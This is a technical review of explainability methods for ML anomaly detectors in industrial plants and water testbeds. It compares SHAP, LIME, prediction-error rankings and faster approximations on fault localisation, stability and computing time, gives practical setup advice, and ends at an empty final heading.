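Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested explainers for industrial control systems (ICS) on 156 manipulations of a single sensor or actuator. Of these, 67 came from attacks on SWaT and on WADI, a water distribution testbed, and 89 from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Three neural networks, a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM, predicted every sensor's next reading from the previous 50 time steps. The anomaly score was the average squared prediction error.

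An engineer can explain such a detector's output by ranking the sensors according to their prediction errors, which doesn't require running the model again. Fung and colleagues compared this ranking with those from SHAP, saliency maps (which use the network's gradients), and LEMNA (which fits a more flexible local model than LIME does). They measured the manipulated sensor's average position in each ranking, divided by the number of sensors. Zero is best, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

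| Detector | Window explained | Prediction error | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ends at the alarm | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| CNN | Starts with the attack | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.112 |
| GRU | Ends at the alarm | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| GRU | Starts with the attack | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| LSTM | Ends at the alarm | 0.171 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| LSTM | Starts with the attack | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.107 |

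At the moment of the alarm, the free ranking was better than SHAP for all three detectors, but it put the manipulated sensor first in only 24% to 39% of detected attacks. An average position of 0.224 means about 11th place out of 51 sensors.

Timing explains part of this. If the alarm comes ten steps into an attack, 40 of the 50 steps in the window are still normal, so the explainer has little attack data to use. If the alarm comes much later, the disturbance has spread and many sensors look abnormal. For the CNN, SHAP's average position was 0.279 when the alarm came in the first 50 steps, 0.113 in the next 50 and 0.182 after that. The other two networks showed the same pattern, though only 9 to 12 attacks per network fell into the middle group.

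Fung and colleagues then explained the window that began exactly when the attack did. They conclude that the machine-learning explainers beat the prediction errors at this timing. In their results, LEMNA did, but SHAP only matched them. This is a best case, because an operator doesn't know when an attack began. A practical alternative is to explain the alarm at once and again when the window contains more of the fault. With one reading per second, waiting 50 seconds fits a 3-minute limit but not a 30-second one. A fast explainer makes such updates feasible.

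The study may underestimate SHAP, because Fung and colleagues didn't use it to explain the anomaly score. The software is written for models with one output, so they applied it to the network's prediction for whichever sensor had the largest error. If manipulating a valve caused a larger error in a level reading than in the valve's own reading, SHAP explained the prediction of the level.

SHAP did have clear advantages in two situations. When windows started with the attack, its average position for actuators with continuous settings was between 0.04 and 0.06, compared with above 0.3 for prediction errors. Its accuracy also hardly changed for attacks that the detector had missed, while the position from prediction errors roughly doubled to between 0.33 and 0.38. On/off actuators were hard for every method, and SHAP's average position for them was 0.275 or worse.

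Gradual faults are another problem. In five simulated cases, replacing a sudden change with a slow drift to the same value delayed the CNN's alarm from 200 seconds to 1,232 and worsened SHAP's average position from 0.223 to 0.362. Five cases are few, but wear and calibration drift resemble these slow drifts much more than the sudden changes in most public data sets.

Operators partly decide how accurate a list needs to be. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists from 1 to 5. Lists of five sensors that omitted the correct one in 10% of attacks averaged 4.14, and those that omitted it in half of attacks averaged 1.57. These ratings are opinions about imagined output, so they don't measure how well anyone would diagnose a fault.

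### Conditional replacement on the same testbed

Mishra and colleagues also used SWaT, with windows of 50 steps. For each attack, they measured the share of manipulated devices that appeared among the first three on the list, then averaged this share over all attacks to get top-3 recall. A second data set, MSDS, has ten measurements from a distributed computing system.

| Explainer | SWaT, top-3 recall | SWaT, time per window | MSDS, top-3 recall |
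|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.059 | none | 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 18.7 s | 0.311 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 21.8 s | 0.915 |
| Conditional, one sensor at a time | 0.537 | 22.0 s | 0.948 |

The values in the first row are 3/51 and 3/10. KernelSHAP did no better than chance on either data set, which suggests a problem with how it was run rather than with Shapley values. The SWaT window has 2,550 inputs. At its default budget, KernelSHAP would sample 7,148 coalitions, fewer than three per input. ShaTS, which estimates Shapley values for whole devices, found seven times as many of the manipulated devices as KernelSHAP did.

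The conditional method, which doesn't use a Shapley average, beat ShaTS with all five detectors that Mishra and colleagues tried on SWaT. In this experiment, choosing realistic replacement values seems to have mattered more than averaging over coalitions. However, they didn't measure how much of the gain came from conditioning. They compared matched and random windows only in example heat maps, where the random windows produced more false positives. Even so, in 14 of 36 attacks, none of the manipulated devices was in the conditional method's top three.

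It took as long as ShaTS, which is surprising because the basic calculation, with 51 sensors and three matching windows, runs the model on only 154 rows, far fewer than a Shapley estimate needs. The timing may include the separate attributions for each time step, which need 50 times as many rows, or the search for matching windows. An engineer who needs only a ranking of sensors should be able to make it much faster.

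### Tennessee Eastman faults and cold rolling

Engineers who use the Tennessee Eastman simulation know which part of the plant each of its 20 standard faults affects. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify these faults and explained its decisions with SHAP and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the network's gradients along a straight path from a baseline row to the alarm row, so it needs access to the network's internals but usually requires far fewer evaluations than SHAP.

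The two methods mostly picked the same features but differed on four faults. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both ranked the reactor temperature and the cooling-water valve highest. Both features belong to the right subsystem, and SHAP's extra computation added nothing in this case.

One of the four disagreements was over a fault in the composition of a feed stream. SHAP ranked the compressor's power use first and a separator temperature second, while integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water temperature first. Neither put the measured feed composition near the top. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because its two top-ranked features had moved further from normal, and they expect the largest deviations close to the root cause. If that is the criterion, an operator could rank the sensors by deviation without using an explainer.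 Gravanis and colleagues report no localisation score, so their preference for SHAP rests on the judgement of people who know the process.

In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues simulated a four-stand steel mill with 42 variables and 20,000 samples, of which 3% were anomalous. They combined eight detectors with KernelSHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, which search for a small change that would make an anomalous sample normal. In their main test, they replaced 20 randomly chosen variables with baseline values, 100 times per alarm, and measured the correlation between the fall in the anomaly score and the sum of the replaced variables' attributions.

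SHAP ranked first with every detector, and cutting its background data from 100 rows to 20 did not worsen its results. LIME did reasonably well with the tree-based detectors but poorly with the best detectors, which were autoencoders (networks that try to reproduce their input).

The test favours SHAP, however, because KernelSHAP chooses its attributions so that their sums match the scores of partly replaced rows, which is very close to what the test measures. The simulation determined which variables each fault affected, so Jakubowski and colleagues could have measured directly how well the explanations identified those variables, but they did not. The closest they come is observing that, for some motor faults, which affect a single variable, SHAP's explanations of the autoencoders concentrated on few features.

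### How the test can decide the winner

A deletion test favors the explainer whose method is most similar to the test itself. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), feature ablation, a form of masking, frequently scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on one measure of faithfulness, probably because the measure repeats the calculation that produced the attributions. Masking, LIME and KernelSHAP performed about equally on a second measure over much of the range.

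Deletion tests create impossible rows, just as the explainers do. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repaired the altered rows so that they described valid network traffic. On neural networks, SHAP's average correlation with the effect of replacing features barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. LIME's fell from 0.28 to −0.07, and integrated gradients dropped from second place to third. SHAP still ranked first after the repair, which makes its lead more credible, but a plant would need its own rules for what counts as a valid row.

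When limited to a small number of altered signals, SHAP can score below LIME even on a test of location. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) gave KernelSHAP and LIME 128 altered signals each to find disturbances in electrical waveforms. On a measure of how much of the attribution falls inside the true disturbance, KernelSHAP scored 0.625 over 150 signals. LIME scored 0.816, but only over 64 signals, because its attributions for the other 86 were all zero. A plant that excluded such all-zero attributions from its own comparison would badly overrate LIME.

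### Does the extra computation find more faults?

In these tests, SHAP's extra computation improved the description of the model more reliably than it improved fault location. SHAP was more faithful to the model than LIME in the cold-rolling and network tests. On real attacks, however, it did worse at the moment of the alarm than prediction errors, which require no extra computation.

None of these studies compares masking, SHEP or AcME-AD with a well-sampled SHAP on the same labelled plant faults, which is the comparison that matters most for this choice. Fung and colleagues came closest, in a preliminary test that shifted one input at a time by two standard deviations. SHAP generally did better than LIME and two forms of masking, and for the CNN on SWaT it ranked the shifted sensor 2.6th on average, against 16.4th for the prediction errors. On real attacks, however, the prediction errors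 did better than SHAP. Injected faults that leave the other sensors unchanged are therefore a poor basis for choosing an explainer.

Shapley values are most worth the extra computation in plants with duplicated sensors or voting logic, where changing one sensor at a time can miss the cause completely. For a long window, the first step is to group the readings by device, since KernelSHAP on thousands of separate inputs may be no better than guessing. Where the sensors are strongly correlated, the first improvement to try is more realistic replacement values. If a plant's detector predicts the sensor readings, the comparison should include the prediction errors and a random ranking.

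### Errors of the explainer and errors of the model

When an explanation ranks the wrong sensor first, the monitoring model is often the cause. In the cold-rolling study, an autoencoder detected 89% of the 37 motor faults. The isolation forest detected none, so those faults triggered no alarms for any explainer to explain.

A detector can also raise the right alarm for reasons that don't point to the fault. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) caused disk, server and software failures in a storage system with 171 measurements. For three of the best detectors, they ranked the measurements by how much each contributed to the detector's score. The rankings were almost indistinguishable from random ones. This may be partly because the labels cover only the components the researchers disabled, while some failures disturbed the whole system. The study didn't test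 SHAP, so it doesn't show whether a better explainer would have found the failed parts.

Explanations based on a detector's internals can also fail to identify the right sensors. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) scored features by how early an isolation forest splits on them. On synthetic anomalies with known causes, the results were 0.498 and 0.499, where 0.5 is chance. The test did not include DIFFI and ExIFFI, which use more information from the trees.

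Detection accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a model locates faults. On SWaT, Mishra and colleagues' autoencoder detected attacks slightly better than their variational autoencoder (F1 of 0.934 versus 0.926), but its top-3 recall with the same explainer was lower (0.425 versus 0.537).

When an explanation misses a known fault, two experiments help to find out why. The first puts normal readings from the faulty sensor into the alarm row, and the second puts its faulty readings into normal rows. Each runs the model on about 100 rows, which takes about a millisecond in the reference case. The second is necessary because replacing a redundant sensor's readings in the alarm row doesn't change the model's output.

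If the score hardly moves in either experiment, the model probably isn't using that sensor, and an explainer that ranks it low is correct. If the score does move, the engineer can rerun SHAP with many more samples. If the sensor then ranks high, the original explainer was too rough or had too few samples. If it still ranks low, the replacement values may be unrealistic, or the model may be responding more to the fault's effects elsewhere in the plant. In an attack on one SWaT valve, for example, ShaTS gave most of the credit to a different valve, and only these checks could show whether the model or the explainer was responsible. If most of the misses come from the model, the plant should change the model before it devotes more computation to explanations.

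## Checking whether the explanation stays the same

An operator who reopens an alarm and finds a different sensor at the top of the list has little reason to trust either version. Stability is how little the attributions change when nothing important about the alarm has changed. There are three kinds, and an explainer can have one without the others:

- **Across repeated runs.** The alarm row, the model and the background data stay the same, and only the explainer's random choices differ.
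- **Across background data.** The explainer uses a different sample of stored rows.
- **Across nearly identical inputs.** The alarm row itself changes slightly, as it does from one reading to the next.

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, call the first kind stability and the third robustness. They point out that robustness depends on stability, because if two runs on the same row disagree, two runs on slightly different rows will too.

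### Measures and number of runs

The standard deviation of a sensor's attribution over repeated runs shows how much the attribution varies, in the units of the anomaly score. To compare two rankings of the sensors, engineers can use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It is the share of sensor pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

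The overlap between the two top-five lists is simpler than Kendall's tau and usually more relevant to an operator. With 52 sensors, 1,081 of the 1,326 pairs that tau compares lie entirely outside the top five, so reordering unimportant sensors can lower tau while the top five stay the same. Many papers express overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two top-five lists that share four sensors have a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67.

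Rankings can change a lot even when the attributions barely change. Suppose the random error in each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.03, about what 42 joining orders gave in the earlier calculation. Sensors with attributions of 0.45 and 0.25 will almost never swap ranks, but sensors at 0.25 and 0.23 will swap in about a third of runs. That swap does little harm if the operator can see that the two are nearly tied.

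Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure this in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They run the explainer 50 times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and find how far down the ranking the distributions stay clearly separated. If the distributions for the top three features are well separated from one another but the fourth overlaps with one of them, the order is reliable only down to third place.

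The number of runs needed depends on what the engineer wants to rule out. If one run in ten puts a different sensor first, five runs have a 59% chance of missing the problem. A 95% chance of seeing it requires 29 runs, which take about a minute with KernelSHAP in the reference case. A standard deviation estimated from five runs has a typical error of about 35%, and 50 runs reduce that to 10%. For an average over all alarms, a few runs on each of several hundred past alarms are better than many runs on a handful, because some alarms are much less stable than others.

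### Why KernelSHAP changes between runs

With fixed background data, KernelSHAP's explanations vary because it samples coalitions at random. *RelShap* (2026) notes that the algorithm instead lists every coalition if the budget is large enough, which at default settings covers models with up to 11 features.

Kelodjou and colleagues measured the variation on eight data sets with 12 to 57 features. They explained each of ten rows per data set 20 times and kept the four most important features each time. Their stability score was the number of features in all 20 lists divided by the number in at least one. This is strict because one different feature in one list lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. With 200 coalitions on data about dry beans, the score was 0.74. This is presumably an average, although they report it for a single row, because lists of four features can't produce a score between 0.6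 and 1.

Their remedy is to choose coalitions layer by layer. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with one feature present or one missing, layer 2 those with two present or two missing, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, KernelSHAP evaluates all 240 coalitions in the first two layers, then draws the other 960 at random from the remaining five. The new version, ST-SHAP, also evaluates all 910 coalitions in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. If the budget covers only complete layers, no coalitions are drawn at random and every run gives the same answer.

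In the reference case, the layers cost:

| Layers completed | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 0.1 s |
| 1 and 2 | 2,756 | 2.8 s |
| 1 to 3 | 46,956 | 47 s |

KernelSHAP's default of 2,152 coalitions is not quite enough to complete layer 2. Raising the number by 28% and using ST-SHAP would remove the variation between runs.

ST-SHAP leaves out information about the middle layers. KernelSHAP's random draws from those layers make each run noisy, but more draws bring the estimate closer to the Shapley values. ST-SHAP's error is the same in every run, so averaging runs doesn't reduce it. With layer 1 alone, its attributions are the corrected SHEP values described earlier, so in the two-out-of-three voting example it would fail every time to single out the three responsible sensors.

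Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 attributions with exact SHAP values on five data sets and concluded that the rankings were almost the same. This is true for the housing data, where the average Kendall's tau was between 0.91 and 0.96. For a random forest on credit card data, it was only 0.64, so the two rankings put 18% of feature pairs in opposite order. The average $R^2$ there was 0.02, so the layer-1 values were barely better than giving every feature the same attribution.

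ST-SHAP's additive model also fit its coalitions about as well as KernelSHAP's did. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because each method was tested on the same coalitions it was fitted to, and the outer layers are often easier to fit. ST-SHAP also did as well as KernelSHAP in a separate comparison with exact SHAP values, which is stronger evidence.

Fixing the random seed is another way to make runs repeat, but later runs then repeat the first run's error too. It also may not work. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the seed they set had no effect on KernelSHAP's coalition sampling.

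### LIME and its stability indices

LIME draws new random rows for each explanation and selects a limited number of features, so both the selection and the coefficients can change between runs. Visani and colleagues proposed an index for each, which Kelodjou and colleagues summarise. The Variable Stability Index measures how consistently repeated runs select the same features, and the Coefficient Stability Index measures how much the coefficients of those features vary. LIME can score well on the first and badly on the second if it always lists the same ten sensors but gives them very different coefficients.

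LIME's stability also depends on the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) computed the Variable Stability Index for a neural network and a boosted-tree model on several data sets. The rank correlation between the two models' index scores was about 0.43 for LIME and 0.88 for the paper's own method. A plant that replaces its detector should therefore test LIME's stability again.

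Conti and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP on four data sets, using the same background data and number of samples. For a random forest, SHAP's ranking was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, while the reverse was true for 0% to 36%. On two of the data sets, SHAP returned practically identical values every time, probably because it had enough samples to cover every coalition. That many samples would not cover every coalition of 52 sensors, so SHAP's advantage could be smaller in a plant.

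### Different background rows

An explainer that gives the same answer every time with one set of background rows can still give a different answer with another. Hwang and colleagues drew five random sets of 100 background rows and explained each test row with each set. On credit data with ten features and a transformer network, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller data sets, the figures were 4.4% and 5.9%. KernelSHAP's sampling budget was large enough to cover every coalition of the ten features, so the changes on the credit data must come from the background rows.

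The attributions themselves changed little. In almost every comparison, the distance between them stayed within the reference level Hwang and colleagues had set for random variation. They suggest that many features had similar attributions, so small shifts could reorder them. Rankings also changed for confident predictions, and on the credit data they were sometimes less stable than those for uncertain ones.

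Using more background rows makes explanations more stable. On the same credit data, the set of top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and 19% with 1,600. In the reference case, 1,600 rows would take 34 seconds, just over a 30-second limit. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew 100 random sets of each size from intensive-care records and used a version of SHAP for neural networks. Going from 100 rows to 1,000 reduced the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable, compared with the factor of 10 that the square-root law predicts. Rankings were more stable for the most and least important variables than for those in between.

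Hwang and colleagues found that replacing random rows with a summary, such as the centres of 100 clusters, gave nearly the same explanation in every run, but often not the one that the full training data gave. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of cases with cluster centres, compared with 6% with random rows, although random rows gave less stable explanations.

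Explanations are harder to keep stable when the input is large. On heart recordings with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues limited KernelSHAP to ten features per explanation, which is also the default in recent versions of the SHAP library. Two runs on the same record shared about five of their ten features on average, and their top three differed in roughly 80% of comparisons. Coalitions and background rows both varied in this test, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the differences. Explanations of a monitoring window with 690 readings could have the same problem.

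Deliberately changing the background data can change SHAP values without the explainer being unstable. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows that even a simple linear model gets drastically different SHAP values when the background changes from a row of zeros to 100 random points. Suppose each degree adds 0.02 to an anomaly score, and a sensor reads 80°C. Its attribution is 0.4 if the background rows come from winter and average 60°C, and 0.2 if they come from summer and average 70°C. Both values are correct because each compares the reading with a different baseline, so a stability test should draw all its background sets from the same pool.

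### The Boston Housing tests

Dandolo and colleagues tested whether KernelSHAP could save time by using fewer rows or fewer coalitions, and concluded that the results may be unreliable. This is the housing test that Zaccaria and colleagues cite against small background samples. The model was a random forest that predicts house prices from 13 features. For each setting, Dandolo and colleagues produced one ranking of the features for the whole model and used Kendall's tau to compare it with the ranking from the full data and the default budget.

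The correlations in the 2021 preprint do not match the rankings printed beside them. Recomputing them from those rankings gives:

| Setting | Printed tau | Recomputed tau | Top five shared with the full run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rows | 0.231 | 0.85 | 4 | 357 s |
| 10 rows | 0.692 | 0.85 | 4 | 426 s |
| 20 rows | 0.103 | −0.15 | 1 | 876 s |
| 100 rows | 0.359 | 0.87 | 4 | 1,856 s |
| 10 coalitions | −0.05 | 0.26 | 2 | 92 s |
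| 25 coalitions | 0.231 | 0.85 | 4 | 222 s |
| 50 coalitions | 0.359 | 0.87 | 4 | 328 s |
| 100 coalitions | 0.821 | 0.92 | 4 | 506 s |

The likely cause is a programming error. A program returns exactly the eight printed values if it compares the two lists of feature names by alphabetical order, place by place, instead of comparing each feature's rank. Those values are meaningless as a measure of how well the rankings agree. Swapping only the two least important features, CHAS and ZN, lowers the correct tau from 1 to 0.97 but the alphabetical one to 0.51, because the two names are far apart in the alphabet. Dandolo and colleagues published the paper in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2023, and anyone citing the correlations should check them against the rankings in that version.

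It is also unclear whether the first test sampled the houses to explain or the background rows. The stated aim was to fit fewer linear models, which would mean explaining fewer houses. But a full run on all 506 houses took 5,640 seconds, so explaining five should have taken about 56 seconds, and the test took 357. The times make more sense if KernelSHAP explained every house with fewer background rows, because part of the time for each explanation doesn't depend on the number of background rows.

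The corrected figures support cutting the number of coalitions, at least for this model. With 100 coalitions instead of the default 2,074, KernelSHAP was 11 times faster and its ranking had a tau of 0.92. Results with ten coalitions were poor because ten values are too few to determine 13 attributions.

In the first test, only the 20-row setting gave a bad result, ranking the number of rooms tenth when every other setting ranked it first or second. Since 5 and 10 rows did much better, this could be an unlucky sample or a mistake, but one run per setting can't show which. The rankings for 100 rows and 50 coalitions are identical, which might be a copying error. If the test did explain every house, averaging over 506 explanations cancelled much of the random error, so the ranking for a single alarm would be less stable than the rankings in the table.

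### Consecutive readings

To test the third kind of stability, engineers can explain two consecutive readings from the same incident. Both explanations should use the same coalitions and background rows, so that random variation doesn't look like a response to the new reading. If the model takes a window of readings, each reading moves one place between windows, so engineers have to match the readings' attributions by clock time or add them up for each sensor before comparing them.

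A large change in the attributions can come from the model rather than the explainer. If a decision tree splits at 80°C, a rise from 79.9°C to 80.1°C can change the score sharply, and the exact Shapley values will change with it. The cases to investigate are those where the attributions change a lot but the score hardly changes.

Published stability measures need some care. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) measures stability by dividing the average change in the attributions by their average size and subtracting the result from 1. It reports nearly perfect stability for models of power-system faults and building energy use, but also describes the energy model's SHAP values as highly sensitive to small changes.

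Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index equal to $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between explanations. One version compares explanations at adjacent time steps. If the distance is in units of the anomaly score, the index can be high even when the explanation is unstable. Suppose an attribution of 0.1 moves from one sensor to another. The distance is 0.14 and the index is 0.88, although the two explanations attribute the anomaly to different sensors.

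Sengupta and colleagues tested explanation methods on brain recordings, motion-sensor data, electricity demand and images, and found that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable. Mutual information, which measures how strongly an input and the output are related across the whole data set, was more stable. But it does not explain individual predictions, and a ranking that stays the same for every alarm, however stable, gives an operator no information about the current one.

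Two other small studies of time series found similar problems. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compared attributions at consecutive time steps for two intensive-care patients during circulatory failure, and found that SHAP, gradient and ablation methods did not reliably give coherent attributions over time. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) explained one sample from each of four data sets with ten different background sets. Of the six methods tested, KernelSHAP was the most sensitive to the choice of background set, while the paper's own method, which treats related features and stretches of time as single players, gave similar results each time. None of these studies used alarms from a process plant, so engineers will have to replay their own alarms to check whether the explanations stay the same.

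### Explainers with no random sampling

AcME-AD and masking with a fixed baseline make no random choices, so each gives the same explanation, with the same errors, every time it runs on the same row. For example, masking always gives redundant sensors zero importance, but it would still get a perfect score on a stability test.

AcME-AD's importance scores can also change sharply between nearly identical readings. Two of the four sub-scores that Zaccaria and colleagues defined depend on whether changing a sensor's reading brings the anomaly score below the alarm threshold. Suppose an alarm scores 0.520 with one sensor at its highest value on record. Replacing that value with the sensor's median lowers the score to 0.501, and no other past value lowers it further. No value clears the alarm, so the sensor's importance is about 0.21. A second later, all the scores are 0.002 lower. The median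 now gives 0.499, which counts as normal, so the importance rises to 0.61. This negligible change could move the sensor from the middle of the list to the top.

Updating the stored data can have a similar effect, because a single faulty reading can become the new lowest or highest quantile. In the same example, suppose the sensor once recorded a false zero, and the model gives a score of 0.80 when the explainer tries that value. The range of scores widens from 0.019 to 0.299, and the importance in the first second falls from 0.21 to 0.10. Leaving out the extreme quantiles prevents this.

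Both problems affect masking less. It doesn't use the alarm threshold, so its attributions jump only if the model's score does, and one false zero barely changes an average over thousands of rows. For either method, engineers can explain the same past alarms before and after each update of the stored data and count how many of the top five sensors change.

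## Choosing an explainer and running it in a plant

An engineer can make most of the choice between explainers with arithmetic, before installing anything. The procedure starts with Shapley values and moves to approximations only if computing Shapley values would exceed the time limit.

1. **Set the time limit.** Work out how long after an alarm an explanation is still useful. In the compressor example this was 3 minutes, or 30 seconds if operators also wanted to prevent a trip.
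2. **Time the model.** Run it on large batches, on the computer that will produce the explanations. Divide the time limit by the time per row to get a row budget. At 10 microseconds per row, 30 seconds allows 3 million rows.
3. **Count the rows for KernelSHAP.** Multiply the number of coalitions by the number of background rows. If the total fits the budget, even during the worst alarm flood on record, use KernelSHAP.
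4. **Use the model's structure.** If the model adds or averages the outputs of decision trees, use TreeSHAP.
5. **Group the readings.** Treat each device, or each section of the plant, as one player.
6. **Train an explainer.** This makes sense if the plant rarely retrains its monitoring model and has enough past or simulated faults to train on.
7. **Use a perturbation explainer.** Test it first on redundant sensors, interactions and stability.

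Anyone with a suitable tree model can go straight to step 4, because TreeSHAP is exact as well as fast.

The multiplication in step 3 also appears in AWS's *Synthetic dataset*, part of the documentation for SageMaker Clarify, a cloud service that runs KernelSHAP. The examples there use one background row, so a model with 20 features needs only 2,088 rows. With 100 background rows, it would need 208,800.

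If KernelSHAP is too slow, the first thing to change is the sampling. In the earlier example, permutation sampling with one random background row per joining order gave a useful estimate after about 170 orders. In the reference case, that many orders would require 8,670 model rows, fewer than SHEP uses. The SHAP library's permutation explainer does not sample this way, so an engineer would have to write the code.

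Perturbation explainers are therefore mainly useful when the model can evaluate fewer than about 9,000 rows in the time available. A model that takes 1 millisecond per row can evaluate 1,000 rows in a second, which is enough for masking, which needs 53 rows, and for AcME-AD with 19 quantiles per sensor.

### Testing a perturbation explainer

To check whether an explainer misses redundant sensors, engineers can list the pairs that measure the same thing and replace each pair's readings in past alarms with normal ones. If the score falls sharply but the explainer ranked both sensors low, it has missed the pair. The remedy is to change the two readings together, as if they came from one sensor. With ten pairs and 100 background rows, the model has to score 1,000 rows per alarm.

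To check how well the explainer handles interactions between sensors, the engineer can compare its top five sensors with those from a long Shapley run, paying most attention to alarms that involve voting logic. Running 1,530 joining orders for each of fifty alarms takes 65 minutes in the reference case, so the job can run overnight.

The stability checks from the previous section matter most for AcME-AD, whose importances can jump near the alarm threshold.

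### When to keep SHAP

A slow process with few alarms gains little from a faster explainer. At one alarm every ten minutes, KernelSHAP runs for 2.2 seconds out of every 600 in the reference case. The engineer can use the spare time to evaluate more coalitions or add background rows.

The choice is also clear for tree models. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan's fault classifier uses LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, so TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values for its raw class scores, which the software then converts into probabilities.

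SHAP is also the better choice for records. An incident report may have to state how much of an anomaly score the leading sensors account for, which AcME-AD's importances can't show. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan plan to give shift operators summaries, process engineers detailed root-cause paths, and auditors compliance reports. A plant could similarly show operators a fast ranking and store Shapley values for auditors.

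If the detector predicts or reconstructs sensor readings, any explainer should first beat the ranking by prediction error on known faults.

The options compare as follows in the reference case:

| Explainer | Model rows | Time | What the output means | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | 0 | Almost none | How badly the detector predicted each reading | Side effects of a fault can outrank its source |
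| Trained network | 0 | Milliseconds | Estimated Shapley values | Faults unlike the training data |
| TreeSHAP | 0 | Under a second | Exact Shapley values | Does not work for other models or for voting trees |
| Masking, one baseline | 53 | 0.5 ms | Fall in the score when one sensor returns to normal | Redundant sensors get zero |
| AcME-AD, 20 quantiles | 1,040 | 10 ms | A ranking, and the past values that would clear the alarm | Misses redundant sensors and jumps near the threshold |
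| LIME, default | 5,000 | 50 ms | Coefficients of a simple model fitted around the alarm | Treats extreme readings like ordinary high ones |
| Exact Shapley values for six groups | 6,400 | 64 ms | Each group's share of the score | Does not identify the sensor |
| Permutation sampling, 170 orders with one background row each | 8,670 | 87 ms | Estimated Shapley values | Sensors with similar values swap ranks between runs |
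| SHEP | 10,501 | 105 ms | Average of the effects of adding and removing a sensor | Interactions among three or more sensors |
| KernelSHAP, default | 215,200 | 2.2 s | Estimated Shapley values | Too few coalitions for long windows |

Strongly correlated sensors can also mislead every method in the table except the prediction errors.

### A water treatment monitor with one reading a second

Franco de la Peña and colleagues' neural network, trained on the SWaT testbed, takes windows of ten samples, with 690 inputs in all. If operators need an explanation within 30 seconds of an alarm, there is time for about 700,000 rows at 43 microseconds per row, the earlier estimate from Oswal and colleagues' run on the same testbed.

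With the accuracy test's settings of 3,428 coalitions and 500 background windows, KernelSHAP has to run the model on 1.7 million rows, which takes 74 seconds. Cutting the background to 100 windows reduces the time to 15 seconds, but there are still only five coalitions per input. TreeSHAP isn't an option because the model isn't a tree ensemble, so the next step is to group the inputs.

With the 44 devices as players, KernelSHAP's default falls to 2,136 coalitions, which take 9 seconds with 100 background windows. Permutation sampling with one background window per order is faster still. It needs 21,500 rows for 500 orders and takes 0.9 seconds, just within even the one-second limit that Franco de la Peña and colleagues set. Exact values for the six processes take 0.3 seconds, so the display can show the process first and the device soon after. This plant doesn't need a trained explainer or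 a perturbation explainer.

The first explanation after an alarm may be less accurate than the published results for ShaTS, because Franco de la Peña and colleagues averaged each device's contribution over every window in the attack, and an operator who has just received an alarm has only one. In one attack, the model kept predicting an anomaly as long as any of the window's ten samples was abnormal, so an alarm can go off with very little fault data. The system should therefore repeat the explanation ten seconds later, when the window has filled with new data, and then show a running average.

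### A packaging monitor with one record an hour

The PIADE data contain hourly records from five packaging machines. Suppose a technician has ten minutes after each record to decide whether to inspect a machine. Zaccaria and colleagues took 65.64 seconds to explain one alarm using KernelSHAP with all 2,725 records from one machine as background data. That is within the ten-minute limit, so the procedure ends at step 3. If all five machines raised alarms in the same hour, one worker process could explain them all at that speed in about five and a half minutes.

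AcME-AD would save 47 seconds, which would make no difference to the technician, who would lose attributions that add up to the score.

A developer who sets this up may see a warning that suggests sampling the background rows or summarising them as clusters. An example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, the documentation for a library that includes SHAP, triggers this warning with only 455 rows. In this setup there is time to use all the rows, so the developer can ignore the warning.

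Sampling more coalitions would be a better use of the spare time. The default for 162 features is 2,372 coalitions, or about 15 per feature. A run with 41 per feature, as in the reference case, would take about three minutes if the 65.64-second run used the default.

AcME-AD is still useful in this plant for its what-if plot, which the technician can open while KernelSHAP runs. It also saves time on large jobs, such as comparing detectors by the features they rely on. If a detector flags 5% of the records, explaining all 136 anomalies takes 2.5 hours with KernelSHAP and 42 minutes with AcME-AD.

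### A fast ranking first, Shapley values afterwards

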